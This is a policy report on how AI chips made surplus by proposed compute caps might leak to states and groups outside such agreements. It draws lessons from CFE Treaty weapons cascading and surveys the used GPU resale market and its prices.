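# Leakage of retired AI chips to uncapped actors through resale and transfer

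## What are retired AI chips, compute caps and arms-control cascading?

A compute cap is an agreed limit on the artificial intelligence (AI) computing power that a state may hold or use. Researchers have proposed international agreements to set such caps and reduce the risk of catastrophe from the most advanced AI systems. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight of these proposals and found that they deal mainly with monitoring chips inside declared data centers, and less with keeping chips from reaching anyone else. Working chips that a cap forces out of use are part of this second, less studied problem.

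Suppose a state has reached its compute cap. A cloud company there buys ten thousand new chips, each faster than any it already owns, and cannot switch them on until it has taken enough older chips out of service. The older chips still work, and a company in a country that never joined the agreement offers to buy them. If the sale goes ahead, the capped state stays within its limit, but the computing power outside the agreement increases.

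A retired chip is one that its owner has taken out of service although it still works. Owners would retire some chips even without a cap, as better ones came out. Surplus chips are only those that owners retire because a cap leaves no room for them. A capped state is one that the cap binds, and an uncapped actor is any state, company or group that it does not bind. Leakage is the movement of chips from capped states to uncapped actors by legal sale, gift or smuggling.

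### AI chips and how to count them

An AI chip is a processor built for training or running AI models in data centers, such as Nvidia's A100, H100 or B200. Most of the arithmetic in AI consists of steps that can run at the same time. AI chips handle such parallel work far better than ordinary processors do, according to *Compute Forecast*, part of the AI 2027 forecasting project.

Training is the process that produces a model. Chips repeatedly run examples through the model, measure its errors and adjust its parameters, the numbers that determine its behavior. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025) puts the training of the Chinese language model DeepSeek-V3 at 3 × 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ of these per second at its peak, so one chip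 alone would need about 96 years. Developers therefore link thousands of chips with fast connections, split the work among them and have them exchange results continually.

Running a finished model, known as inference, is much less demanding than training one. The parameters stay fixed, each request needs only a small group of chips, and the groups can work separately. A buyer with a few dozen old chips could run many useful models but could not come close to training a leading one.

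Chips differ so much in speed that a bare count of them is a poor guide to what their owner can do. US export rules use a measure called total processing performance (TPP): a chip's peak operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the operation. Bit length is the number of binary digits in each number that the chip handles. Without that multiplication, a chip could double its score simply by working on shorter and less precise numbers. The calculation for two well-known chips runs as follows:

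- A100: 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second × 16 = a TPP of 4,992
- H100: 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second × 16 = a TPP of 15,824

An A100, Nvidia's best chip in 2021, counts as about 0.32 H100-equivalents (4,992 divided by 15,824), where one H100-equivalent is the computing power of a single H100. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, uses a slightly different method in *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026). It compares chips by their peak 8-bit operations and uses 16-bit figures for chips that cannot do 8-bit work. On that scale, Google's TPUv7 counts as about 2.3 H100-equivalents.

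Both methods measure peak arithmetic speed and leave out memory. IAPS's *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s* explains that the rate at which a chip moves data to and from memory affects how large a model it can train and how efficiently it works. According to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, the H100 and the later H200 contain the same logic die, but the H200 has more and newer memory and runs models better. A cap measured in H100-equivalents would count the two chips equally.

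Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's cumulative stock at more than 15 million H100-equivalents in early 2026. One percent of that is 150,000 H100-equivalents, the equivalent of roughly 475,000 A100s.

### Three kinds of compute cap

A unit cap limits the number of chips, regardless of how powerful each one is. None of the eight proposals is an obvious example, although Koopmanschap and Barten list limits on chip production in two of them. A production limit restricts new supply but not chips already installed.

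A capacity cap limits total computing power, measured for example in H100-equivalents. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, calls this a hardware cap. In his example, an owner limited to 5,000 trillion operations per second could have 5 H100s or 16 A100s. Two of the proposals in Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison strictly limit processing speed, to 10¹⁹ and 10²⁰ operations per second. These limits equal roughly 10,000 and 100,000 H100s, the scale of a large data center rather than a whole country.

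A training-run cap limits the number of operations used to train one model, however many chips the developer owns. Four of the eight proposals set such a cap. Scher and colleagues would prohibit training above 10²⁴ FLOP, and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah and colleagues, 2025) would set the cap at 10²⁵. The other two would allow runs up to 10²⁷, a thousand times the lowest figure.

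These designs would produce very different numbers of surplus chips. If the company's ten thousand new chips are TPUv7s, a unit cap would require it to retire ten thousand old chips of any kind, presumably its weakest. Under a capacity cap, the new chips would use up 23,000 H100-equivalents, so the company would have to retire 23,000 H100s or about 73,000 A100s. Under a training-run cap, it would not have to retire any, because it could own any number of chips as long as no single run exceeded the limit.

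Barnett also describes a budget of operations over a period, such as 10²¹ FLOP a month, which could make chips surplus even if nobody counts them. A single H100 at full speed would use up that budget in about twelve days. A second H100 would finish the work sooner but wouldn't increase the total allowed that month, so its owner would have good reason to sell it.

How soon a capacity cap would force a state to give up chips depends on how much growth the cap allows. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025. A state whose holdings grew at that rate would reach a cap set at twice its initial holdings in about eight months.

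No compute cap of any of these kinds is in force. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) says the international proposals are at "the conceptual or early negotiation stage" and depend on technology that is not yet good enough, such as reliable on-chip meters. Nobody has therefore observed a chip made surplus by a cap, and any account of where such chips would go is an inference from other cases, such as arms control.

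### The CFE Treaty and cascading

The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE), signed on 19 November 1990 and in force from 9 November 1992, limited the equipment that two groups of states could keep between the Atlantic and the Urals. The groups were the sixteen members of NATO and the six members of the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact. Each group could keep 20,000 battle tanks, 30,000 armored combat vehicles, 20,000 pieces of artillery, 6,800 combat aircraft and 2,000 attack helicopters. The Arms Control Association's *The Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) Treaty* describes how the members of each alliance then divided these totals among themselves, which in effect gave every state its own ceiling. In the vocabulary of compute caps, this was a unit cap, because it counted items regardless of their quality. The treaty's *Protocol on Existing Types of Conventional Armaments and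 Equipment* (1990) lists the T-34, a Soviet tank of the Second World War, together with the T-80 and the American M-1, and each counted as one tank. The cap lasted until 2023, when Russia withdrew and the NATO members suspended their participation (Graef, *The end of the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe*).

Some working equipment escaped the count. The legal analysis in *Article III*, a page kept by the Federation of American Scientists, lists seven exceptions, including equipment awaiting disposal after decommissioning and equipment awaiting export. A tank could therefore stop counting while it was still in the country. The negotiators foresaw that a state might abuse the exceptions, so they required exempted numbers to match its normal practice. The analysis gives the example of a state that had always kept about 50 tanks for research and then declared 500. The drafters of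 a compute cap would likewise have to decide whether to count a retired chip in a warehouse. Counting it gives the owner a reason to get rid of it quickly, while exempting it lets the owner build up a reserve.

A state with more equipment than its ceiling allowed could destroy the excess, convert some of it to other uses within limits, or hand it to another state, which is called cascading. According to a history of the treaty's inspections hosted by FAS, the United States, Germany, the Netherlands and Italy gave thousands of tanks and other weapons to NATO allies such as Turkey, Greece and Spain. With each item, the recipient also took on the "reduction liability", the duty to remove one item of that category from the count. It could meet this duty by keeping the newer tank and scrapping an older one of its own. The donors avoided the cost of destruction, and the alliance ended up with more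 modern and more uniform equipment.

The recipients had ceilings too. In Hansard (1993), the record of Parliament, Baroness Chalker told the House of Lords on behalf of the British government that the transfers to Greece and Turkey had to fit within the treaty's limits. Cascading therefore moved weapons among states that the treaty already bound. An uncapped actor that bought surplus chips would not have to stay under a ceiling or scrap old chips in return. This is the largest difference between the two cases, and it suggests that leakage could add more to a buyer's total than cascading added to a recipient's.

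### Three routes out of a capped state

Chips could leave a capped state by legal sale, government transfer or smuggling. In a legal sale, the owner sells to a foreign buyer without breaking any law. In a government transfer, one state gives, lends or sells chips to another as a matter of policy, as NATO governments did with tanks. Smuggling means moving chips to a place or user that the law forbids, often by declaring a false destination. One chip can travel by more than one route, for example if a dealer in a permitted country buys it legally and then smuggles it elsewhere.

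Where the law permits it, sale is the most likely route for chips because most AI chips belong to companies, whereas the tanks belonged to governments. Koopmanschap and Barten, using Epoch AI's data, report that researchers can trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the company that owns them. A government that wanted to cascade chips to an ally would usually have to buy or requisition them first, while a company with surplus chips can look for the best price.

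The same chip sale can be legal or smuggling depending on the export rules in force, which can change quickly. Until January 2026, US officials presumed that they would refuse a license to export an H200 to China. A rule in the Federal Register (2026) then moved chips with a TPP below 21,000 and limited memory bandwidth, including the H200, to case-by-case review.

Chips may be hard to find once they have left. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that satellites can reliably spot a data center of about 10,000 H100-equivalents, mostly by its cooling equipment, if nobody is trying to hide it. A site with 100 H100-equivalents, or a little over 300 A100s, fits inside a 12-meter shipping container and has no distinctive features visible from above.

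An uncapped actor can also use chips without having them, by renting computing power over the internet from a cloud company whose chips may be on another continent. Epoch AI notes that even OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading developers, mostly rent their chips from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. Rented chips stay where they are, count against the capped state's ceiling and remain under the control of an owner who can cut the customer off, so renting is not leakage. But it meets some of the same demand, and only one of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared would restrict cloud access for countries outside the agreement.

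The owner of surplus chips could also ship them to its own data center in an uncapped country and rent them out from there without selling them. The cap would still cover those chips if it applied to chips by their owner's nationality rather than by their location.

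## Where did the weapons made surplus by the CFE Treaty go?

Members of the CFE Treaty scrapped or disabled most of the weapons it made surplus. By May 1996 they had removed more than 58,000 tanks, guns, aircraft and other limited items from the count, according to the final document of their first review conference (reproduced with the treaty by the nonproliferation organization NTI, 1990). NATO members passed about 4,200 items to one another. The Soviet Union moved some 57,000 items out of the treaty's area before it signed. Members sold or gave far fewer weapons to states that never joined the treaty, and most of those sales and gifts on record had more to do with the end of the Cold War than with the treaty's ceilings.

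### How the NATO transfer plan worked

Each state had 40 months to reduce its weapons by at least the amount by which its declared holdings exceeded its ceiling. To count a tank toward this reduction, the state had to destroy it, convert it for civilian use, put it on static display or use it as a ground target, so tanks it sold did not count.

Under Article VIII, a donor could lower its liability if another member of its alliance notified a matching change. An ally with room under its own ceiling could add the incoming tanks to its holdings, but one without room had to raise its own liability by the same number and get rid of older tanks.

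Suppose an ally with a ceiling of 1,000 tanks holds 950 and accepts 100 from a donor. It has room for 50 and must scrap 50 old tanks to take the rest. The donor has 100 fewer tanks to destroy and the recipient has 50 more, so the transfer saves 50 tanks. Cascading could therefore save tanks from destruction by filling unused room under the recipients' ceilings, but it could not lift the alliance above its overall limit. Once the allies had shared out that limit in full, a state could raise its ceiling only if another lowered its own.

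The US Congress authorized the American part of the plan in December 1991. According to the text on govinfo, the law aimed to strengthen NATO's forces, make their equipment more uniform and share the burden of defense better. Justia's *22 U.S.C. § 2799b* (2020) allowed the president to transfer only tanks, armored combat vehicles and artillery that had been in US stocks inside the treaty area on the day the treaty was signed, and only to NATO states it covered. The transfers could be gifts, and NATO could provide the inspection, repair and transport. OpenJurist's *22 USC 2799c* required that Congress receive a country-by-country list of the transfers that members of both alliances made in carrying out the treaty.

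The first plan covered 2,578 tanks, 1,114 armored combat vehicles and 180 pieces of artillery. The final totals were 2,450 tanks, 1,274 armored combat vehicles and 482 pieces of artillery, according to an August 1994 Pentagon report reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists.

| Recipient | Tanks, by donor | Armored combat vehicles | Artillery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turkey | 1,017 (US 932, Germany 85) | 534 | 203 |
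| Greece | 840 (US 671, Netherlands 169) | 350 | 255 |
| Spain | 311 (US) | 100 | 24 |
| Denmark | 110 (Germany) | 0 | 0 |
| Norway | 92 (Germany) | 136 | 0 |
| Portugal | 80 (US) | 154 | 0 |
| Total | 2,450 | 1,274 | 482 |

Turkey and Greece received three-quarters of the tanks. The United States supplied 1,994 of the 2,450 tanks, or about four-fifths. Italy's only contribution was 97 armored combat vehicles for Turkey.

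### Why the United States gave up more than it owed

The American liability was 1,898 tanks. The United States transferred 1,994 and paid contractors to destroy 639 M-47s, an old American type, nearly all of them at Buccino in Italy. The total of 2,633 tanks was 735 more than the liability. The United States also exceeded its liability in the other two categories. It transferred 636 armored combat vehicles against a liability of 375, and transferred or destroyed 184 pieces of artillery against a liability of 109.

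The most likely explanation is that the liability was a minimum. The US ceiling was 4,006 tanks, so a liability of 1,898 implies a starting stock of about 5,904. Subtracting the 2,633 tanks that the United States gave away or destroyed leaves about 3,271, well below the ceiling. This calculation is rough, because the army could also move tanks in and out of Europe for other reasons, but it fits the decline in American forces there. FAS gives their strength in November 1995 as 107,166 people, less than half of the 250,000 that a companion agreement allowed. On these figures, the treaty accounts for roughly 70 percent of the tanks given away or destroyed, and the rest were tanks that a shrinking army no longer needed.

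The figures for aircraft and helicopters support this reading. The United States had 334 combat aircraft in the area against a ceiling of 784, and 341 attack helicopters against a ceiling of 518. It did not have to reduce either category, and it cascaded no aircraft or helicopters.

### What the recipients' ceilings prevented

Because all six recipients had ceilings of their own, the plan modernized their armies but did not itself arm anyone outside the treaty. Critics at the time doubted that the ceilings would hold. *Nato adds fuel to Balkans arms race* (Block, 1993), a report in the British newspaper The Independent, cited figures from the British American Security Information Council, a think tank. Greece had started with 1,879 tanks and received 916 more, an increase of 49 percent, while Turkey had started with 3,928 and received 1,057 more, an increase of 27 percent. Both countries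 were supposed to destroy old tanks as the new ones arrived, but defense experts believed they were not.

The think tank's numbers are higher than those the British government gave in Hansard, which were 843 tanks delivered to Greece and 837 to Turkey by October 1993. The think tank may have included tanks delivered outside the plan, such as 75 Leopard 1s that Germany gave Greece.

The timetable also explains part of the complaint. Members had agreed to count the 40-month reduction period from 17 July 1992, and they had 16 months to complete the first quarter of their reductions. That deadline was still four months away when Block wrote in July 1993, so Greece and Turkey could legally hold both the old tanks and the new ones for a time. According to the Federation of American Scientists, every NATO member had met its reduction goals by November 1995.

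Bowers, Laurance and colleagues point out in *Coping with Surplus Weapons* (1995), a collection from the Bonn International Center for Conversion, that some recipients were below their treaty ceilings before the transfers, so their holdings could rise substantially without a breach. Because Greece and Turkey were rivals, Germany and the United States tried to avoid favoring either by dividing deliveries between them in proportion.

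Members could also become stronger without increasing their number of weapons. Aslan (2024) observes in *The Suspension of the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE)* that they gave priority to more capable weapons under the treaty.

### What the treaty said about exports

None of the CFE Treaty's 23 articles forbids members to sell or give treaty-limited weapons to non-member states. By contrast, international agreements already restricted or banned the transfer of nuclear and chemical weapons.

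The treaty made exporting weapons a poor way to avoid destroying them. States declared their holdings when they signed the treaty in 1990 and again when it entered into force in 1992, and the larger figure set the minimum number they had to remove. A state that sold 500 tanks abroad between the two dates would still have to remove as many as if it had kept them. It could lower that number only if an ally made a matching change.

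The exemption for equipment awaiting export was the main gap. A state only had to keep such equipment away from the sites declared for inspection, or keep it at no more than ten of them and make sure inspectors could tell it apart from the other equipment there. In principle, a tank already earmarked for export when the state made its declaration would also not have added to the state's reduction liability.

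The rules were stricter for decommissioned weapons awaiting disposal than for those awaiting export. The Federation of American Scientists' *Article IX* explains that the exception for decommissioned weapons was meant to help a state near its ceiling bring in new equipment. A state could exempt only one percent of its holdings this way, or 250 items if that was more. The treaty set no such limit for weapons awaiting export and relied instead on the normal-practice rule, under which a state that reported an unusually high number in more than two successive years had to explain it if another member asked.

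The CFE Treaty's members had not settled what to do with surplus weapons by 1996. Their review conference discussed equipment exports and sent the disposal of decommissioned weapons and of weapons beyond the required reductions back to the treaty's consultative group for more work.

### Soviet weapons moved beyond the Urals

The treaty's area ended at the Urals, so states had to reduce only the weapons they had declared west of the mountains at signature. Between January 1989 and the signing, the Soviet Union moved 16,400 tanks, 15,900 armored combat vehicles and 25,000 pieces of artillery east of the Urals, according to figures its government gave in June 1991 in the *Statement of the Representative of the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1991), hosted by the Federation of American Scientists. About half of the tanks went to army units in the east of the country, and the rest went into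 storage.

The statement attributed the move to unilateral cuts, the withdrawal of Soviet troops from Eastern Europe and a new defensive doctrine. These reasons explain why the weapons left Eastern Europe, but not fully why so many ended up in storage just outside the treaty's area. Negotiations had opened in Vienna in March 1989, so Soviet planners knew that ceilings were coming while much of the equipment was still west of the Urals. The move alarmed other governments enough to put ratification in doubt, according to the Jamestown Foundation, a US research organization.

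To settle the dispute, the Soviet government promised to destroy or convert 6,000 tanks, 1,500 armored combat vehicles and 7,000 pieces of artillery beyond the Urals by the end of 1995. These 14,500 items equaled about a quarter of what it had moved. It also promised not to store the withdrawn weapons in complete sets for military formations, which would have made a quick return to Europe easier. The pledge was separate from the treaty.

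Russia inherited the Soviet pledge to destroy weapons but missed the deadline at the end of 1995. As the deadline approached, a senior defense ministry official said there was not enough money to do the work. Russia had by then destroyed 1,141 tanks, 608 armored combat vehicles and 2,709 pieces of artillery, 31 percent of the total. In 1996 Moscow agreed to honor the pledge, according to Jamestown Foundation's *Russia Reaches Agreement on CFE*.

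The terms Russia attached, which NTI reproduces, show how little it wanted to spend. Russia could leave tanks outdoors with their hatches and engine covers open and invite experts to examine a sample before it scrapped them. If it fell up to 2,300 tanks short, it could destroy extra armored combat vehicles first and deal with the tanks later, as money allowed.

Most of this equipment stayed with the state that had signed the treaty. The breakup of the Soviet Union created an exception. In its 1996 statement, Russia committed to working with Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan on weapons on their territory. Kazakhstan had joined the treaty, but Uzbekistan had not. Some of the weapons covered by the Soviet pledge were therefore in a state without ceilings, although nobody had sold, given or smuggled them there. The statement does not give their number.

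### East German weapons sold abroad

The best documented case of weapons going to outsiders involves East Germany's armed forces. At unification in October 1990, the West German military took over about 2,300 of their tanks, 6,600 armored vehicles, 2,500 pieces of artillery and 1.2 million firearms. It soon decided that it did not want 98 percent of the tanks, because they depended on Russian spare parts and did not meet German technical standards. Unified Germany had also accepted the ceilings meant for West Germany alone, so it had to make the second-largest reductions of any treaty member.

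Bowers and colleagues list the exports in detail. Two of the largest buyers were neutral states that had not joined the treaty:

- Finland took 100 T-72 tanks, 110 infantry fighting vehicles, 447 pieces of artillery, 100,000 Kalashnikov rifles and more than 46,000 tons of ammunition.
- Sweden took about 800 lightly armored transport vehicles, 5 T-72s for its own use, and spare parts from 228 self-propelled howitzers.

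Finland and Sweden received less than 5 percent of East Germany's tanks, and Finland received about 18 percent of East Germany's artillery. These figures are approximate because the records were poor. Sweden reportedly bought 800 vehicles of a type for which East Germany's own list shows only 529, and the German defense ministry gave parliament conflicting totals for several categories.

Far more weapons could have been exported. In its last months, the East German government signed 44 contracts to sell weapons to foreign governments and arms dealers at very low prices. One American dealer was to receive 1,200 T-55 tanks at $10,000 each and 200 T-72s at $200,000 each. The West German military intervened, and the dealers' contracts depended on official licenses, so these tanks probably never left. The CFE Treaty had not yet been signed, so the barrier to these sales was national export controls.

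Other weapons may have gone further than Germany intended. Germany sent Turkey more than 300,000 Kalashnikovs under an agreement that banned re-export without German approval. Relief workers later told one of the collection's contributors that Kurdish militias in northern Iraq had rifles, which he concluded were East German. This is weak evidence, and the treaty never covered rifles, but it illustrates the risk that a permitted recipient will pass weapons on.

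Unification was the main cause of these sales. It gave Germany a second army's equipment all at once, and Germany would have had little use for it under any ceiling. Its army planned to keep 2,384 tanks, excluding war reserves, although the treaty allowed it 4,166. The treaty mainly affected when Germany sold the equipment and what it chose to sell. Officials told members of parliament that exports would become harder after ratification, which was a reason to sell quickly.

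Cost also encouraged exports. IFSH, a peace research institute in Hamburg, puts the cost of the required reductions at more than 100 million German marks and argues that this gave several states, including some in Central and Eastern Europe, a strong incentive to export. Exporting a weapon also saved the cost of guarding it until a scrapyard was ready. The German government expected to earn about 1.5 billion marks from East German equipment by 1997. IFSH calls "disarming Europe by arming other regions" morally questionable at best, even where the treaty permitted it.

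The treaty counted weapons regardless of their quality, so Germany could meet its obligation by destroying its worst ones. All 140 combat aircraft it destroyed were older MiG-21s. It scrapped none of its MiG-23s, Su-22s or MiG-29s, and by the end of 1993 it had more than 139 aircraft scheduled for export or awaiting a decision. It likewise began with T-54 and T-55 tanks and left the T-72s, which were easier to sell. The destruction requirement therefore did little to keep the most useful surplus weapons off the market.

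### American surplus, and how much the ceilings explain

Figures for American surplus sent outside the treaty area are much harder to find. The 1991 law covered only transfers to NATO states, but the United States could still use its other military aid programs for transfers elsewhere. A 1995 US government assessment, quoted by Bowers and colleagues, describes American and European donations and leases of large warships to a number of countries but gives no total.

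According to the same assessment, the CFE Treaty started the flow of cheap surplus onto world markets and the end of the Cold War then accelerated it. But Germany also exported surplus that the treaty did not limit. It had sold 39 former East German naval vessels to Indonesia by January 1993, and it sent others to Tunisia, Uruguay and the Baltic states. It exported rifles, trucks and ammunition on a large scale too. Later work on small arms by BICC, the Bonn center, finds that Germany relied mainly on exports just after unification and turned to destruction only afterward. If surplus was going abroad whether or not the treaty limited it, something other than the treaty's limits was driving most of the sales.

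States also sell old weapons when no treaty or political upheaval is involved. Small Arms Survey's *Scraping the barrel* (2011) reports that wealthy states routinely replace major weapons every 10 to 20 years. Most have no systematic policy of destroying the old ones, and they sell them to offset the cost of the new equipment or donate them to save on storage.

Later holdings support the same conclusion. The Arms Control Association's *Endgame* (1999) compares NATO's holdings with its treaty limits after the Czech Republic, Hungary and Poland had joined. The allies held 16,540 tanks and were allowed 22,664. Across all five weapon categories, they were 28 percent below their limits. Governments had cut their forces well beyond what the treaty required, so by then the limits were no longer the cause of most of their surplus.

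## What happens to AI chips when a data center replaces them?

Data centers already replace AI chips for commercial reasons, and what happens to those chips is the closest available evidence of where surplus chips would go under a cap. Owners keep many of them for less demanding work and sell others in a used-hardware market that became more organized in 2026. Prices vary widely, but old chips have kept more of their value than many analysts expected, mainly because computing power has been scarce.

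### Where a replaced chip can go

An owner's simplest choice is to keep the chip and give it easier work. *Used GPUs for AI*, Philpot's overview of the trade for the hardware company Luxor Technology, describes the usual sequence. (A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is the type of AI chip that Nvidia makes.) A chip trains leading models for its first two years. In years three and four it runs finished models for users who expect an immediate answer, and in years five and six it handles large batches of work that can wait. The industry calls this sequence the value cascade, and unlike the cascading of tanks, it can happen inside one company.

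An owner who no longer wants a chip can sell it directly, through a broker or marketplace, or to an IT asset disposition (ITAD) firm. ITAD firms buy old equipment in bulk, wipe its data, test it and resell it.

Some chips go back to a vendor or a financier. Barkr's *GPU Resale vs Rental* (2026), a market report from a company that values loan collateral, describes investment vehicles that own chips and lease them to data centers. When a lease ends, the owner can lease the chips to someone else or sell them. The server makers Dell, HPE and Supermicro run programs for refurbished equipment with warranties of one or two years, according to Introl's *Secondary GPU Markets*.

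Dealers can also strip a server for parts, which include ordinary processors, storage drives and memory as well as AI chips. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* estimates that contract prices for common types of server memory rose four- to fivefold in the year to early 2026. The AI chips are harder to sell outside their server. Philpot found a used circuit board with eight A100s on eBay for about $14,500, or $1,800 a chip, when dealers were asking $7,800 for a single refurbished A100 card.

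Shredding makes sense for chips that have failed, or for owners who must prove that no data survives. But most of the data risk is in the storage drives, because an AI chip's memory loses its contents when the power goes off. Since a working A100 sells for thousands of dollars, owners probably shred few of them, though this is an inference from prices, not a measurement.

### What the largest cloud companies do with old chips

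Matt Garman, the head of Amazon Web Services (AWS), said in February 2026 that AWS had never retired a working A100. Customers still wanted the chips, he said in remarks reported by Fintool, a financial information service. Newer chips gain speed on AI work by using less precise numbers, but some customers run scientific calculations that need the older chips' precision.

Amazon disclosed in its annual filing for 2024 that it had retired some servers and networking equipment early, mostly in the fourth quarter. IntuitionLabs' *Used AI GPU Prices 2026* (2026), a survey of used prices and warranties, notes that the filing does not establish whether these servers held AI chips or whether Amazon resold them.

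Microsoft stopped renting out servers with three older Nvidia chips, the K80, P100 and P40, in August and September 2023, and servers with the newer V100 in September 2025. The dates when rentals ended do not show what Microsoft did with the chips afterward.

Dealers describe a much larger flow. Philpot names the big cloud companies as the main suppliers of used chips, and Standard Mobile Company's *The Rise of Refurbished GPUs* (2026), an article from a hardware reseller, claims that the largest technology companies are clearing out clusters barely two years old. Garman's statement covers only one chip at one company, but he was describing his own company's equipment, while the reseller gives no source. Philpot's other suppliers include companies that have closed AI projects and Bitcoin miners that had moved into AI. Barkr reports that the first sizable batches of Nvidia's Blackwell generation,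 which includes the B200, reached resellers in early 2026 mainly from canceled orders and reassigned leases, so some "used" chips have never run in a data center.

Chips that a company designed for its own data centers, such as Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium, seem to stay there. Philpot and IntuitionLabs describe a trade in used Nvidia chips but mention no resale of retired TPUs or Trainium chips. Amazon rents out its Trainium chips and reports that the second generation is largely sold out and the third nearly fully booked. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, has said that Amazon may one day sell racks of its chips to others, but he was talking about new ones. A buyer of retired custom chips would also need the racks, networking and software that the designer built around them, which would probably lower the chips' resale value.

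### How the used-chip trade works

The main buyers are neoclouds, smaller cloud companies that specialize in renting out AI chips. A used server with eight H100s cost them roughly $150,000 to $180,000 in early 2026, according to Philpot, compared with about $500,000 for a new server with the latest B300s. Research institutions and smaller businesses also buy used chips, as do companies in regions where new ones are hard to get. Purchases by this last group are relevant to leakage because they suggest that used chips already flow to places with limited access to new ones.

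Professional buyers prefer whole servers. Barkr's early sales data suggest that eight-chip servers sell about four times faster than individual cards, because a card is no use without a compatible machine. The problem is worse for chips in Nvidia's SXM format, which need a special circuit board. A Reddit user quoted by IntuitionLabs said that an A100 in this format could cost as little as $2,500 "since most can't do anything with them."

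Dealers distinguish between used chips, which they sell as is, and refurbished ones, which have been tested and certified. Alta Technologies, an American reseller, puts its equipment through a multi-point inspection. Other sellers advertise burn-in tests, which run a chip under heavy load for a long period to expose faults. Philpot estimates that refurbished H100s sell for 15 to 25 percentage points more than untested ones.

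Warranties rarely transfer when a chip is resold. ServerMonkey, another reseller, gives most servers a one-year warranty that covers only the original buyer. Alta offers 90 days on most listings and three years to some end users, and its warranties are also non-transferable. Nvidia publishes no standard warranty period for its data-center chips and tells owners to check each product. A chip that has been resold several times therefore probably has no warranty.

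Brokers have long traded used chips through private contacts, but several companies are now trying to build open marketplaces. On July 17, 2026, Compute Exchange, which had until then arranged rentals of computing power, opened a marketplace for used and refurbished chips, mainly H100s and A100s. According to SiliconANGLE's *Compute Exchange opens secondary market for used Nvidia H100 and A100 GPUs* (2026), a buyer submits a request, and the company matches it with suppliers and helps with shipping and completing the deal. Requests have ranged from hundreds of chips to tens of thousands, though they may not all lead to sales. Ten thousand H100s would be enough to fill a large data center.

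In August 2026 a competitor, NodeStream, announced a marketplace that lists each item's price, quantity and seller location. According to its press release in Fortune (2026), NodeStream vets every buyer and seller in advance to make deals less risky for both sides. Stoa's *The market behind AI hardware* advertises a third marketplace, where customers can choose new, refurbished or used servers with four or eight chips.

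Large lots also appear on eBay. In October 2026, Core 4 Solutions listed a decommissioned 300-rack supercomputer there with 9,600 A100s for $59.7 million, according to Tom's Hardware's *IT vendor lists massive $60 million AI supercomputer on eBay*. The A100s are equivalent to about 3,000 H100s.

### What used A100s and H100s cost

Published prices for the same chip differ by a factor of two or more, partly because some are for bare cards and others are for chips in complete servers, and because the A100 comes in versions with 40 and 80 gigabytes of memory. Most are also asking prices, and sellers often accept less. The table also includes figures from Hashrate Index's *Announcement*, which introduces an index of server prices, and Harrison's *What a Retired H100 Is Actually Worth*, an article for the disposal firm HOBI.

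| Source | Date | A100, each | H100, each | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philpot | Early 2026 | $7,800–18,900 | $18,750–22,500, in a used server | Listings and dealer estimates |
| Barkr | April 2026 | $10,000–15,000 | $25,000–30,000 | Listings and private sales data |
| Standard Mobile Company | April 2026 | $2,800–4,500 | – | Reseller's claim, no source |
| Reddit users, in IntuitionLabs | August 2026 | $2,000–4,000 | – | Hearsay about eBay prices |
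| Compute Exchange, in IntuitionLabs | Third quarter of 2026 | $7,000–9,500 (80 GB) | $16,000–27,000 | Supplier quotes and broker data |
| Tom's Hardware | October 2026 | $6,200, with servers and racks | – | Asking price |
| Hashrate Index | Undated | – | $30,750, in a refurbished server | Median asking price |
| Harrison | Undated | – | $15,000–20,000 | Disposal firm's report |

Asking prices can be well above what people pay. In the rental market, for example, an index of actual H100 rentals was at $2.74 an hour in mid-October 2026, while the median advertised rate was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). Hashrate Index found that the most expensive refurbished H100 server was listed at 1.73 times the price of the cheapest.

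Sources also disagree about the price trend. Philpot reports that used H100s sold for as much as $50,000 during the shortage of mid-2024 and that prices then fell sharply. Barkr's resale index, by contrast, rose from a base of 100 in July 2024 to 113.9 in June 2025, slipped to 105.5 that December and reached a record 118.2 in March 2026. The index compares each chip model with its own earlier price, so a change in which models are on sale does not distort it.

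Much of this conflict arises because Barkr's index begins only after prices had fallen from their peak. Barkr places that peak in late 2023, when an H100 cost more than $40,000. By its own figures, an H100 in April 2026 cost at least a quarter less than at the peak. The record is therefore a 21-month high, and it covers several models together. Philpot's later date for the peak remains hard to reconcile with the index, though a few desperate buyers could have paid $50,000 without moving the average much.

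Price changes since launch differ greatly by chip generation. *Доходность выше, чем у Bitcoin* (MPAK, 2026), a Russian technology news report, gives September 2026 figures from the price-data firm Silicon Data. The A100 had fallen to about 25 percent of its launch price, and the H100 had lost less than half of its launch price. A B200 cost 58 percent more than at its launch about a year earlier. *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown* (James, 2026) reports that in China, where restrictions limit supply, five-year-old A100 servers had tripled in price to as much as $82,000 by June.

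Barkr estimates that an H200 may sell for twice as much as an H100 because it has more memory. If a cap counts the two chips equally, an owner who has to give up one would rather give up the H100.

Most of the firms that publish these numbers make money from the trade. Luxor, which runs Hashrate Index and employs Philpot, sells AI hardware. HOBI and Standard Mobile Company earn money from resale, and Barkr sells valuations to lenders who accept chips as collateral. Carmen Li runs Compute Exchange and founded Silicon Data, whose figures help buyers and sellers set prices. The figures may be right, but no organization without a stake in the trade has checked them against a large set of completed sales. SemiAnalysis noted in July 2026 that lenders had no good reference for used chip prices.

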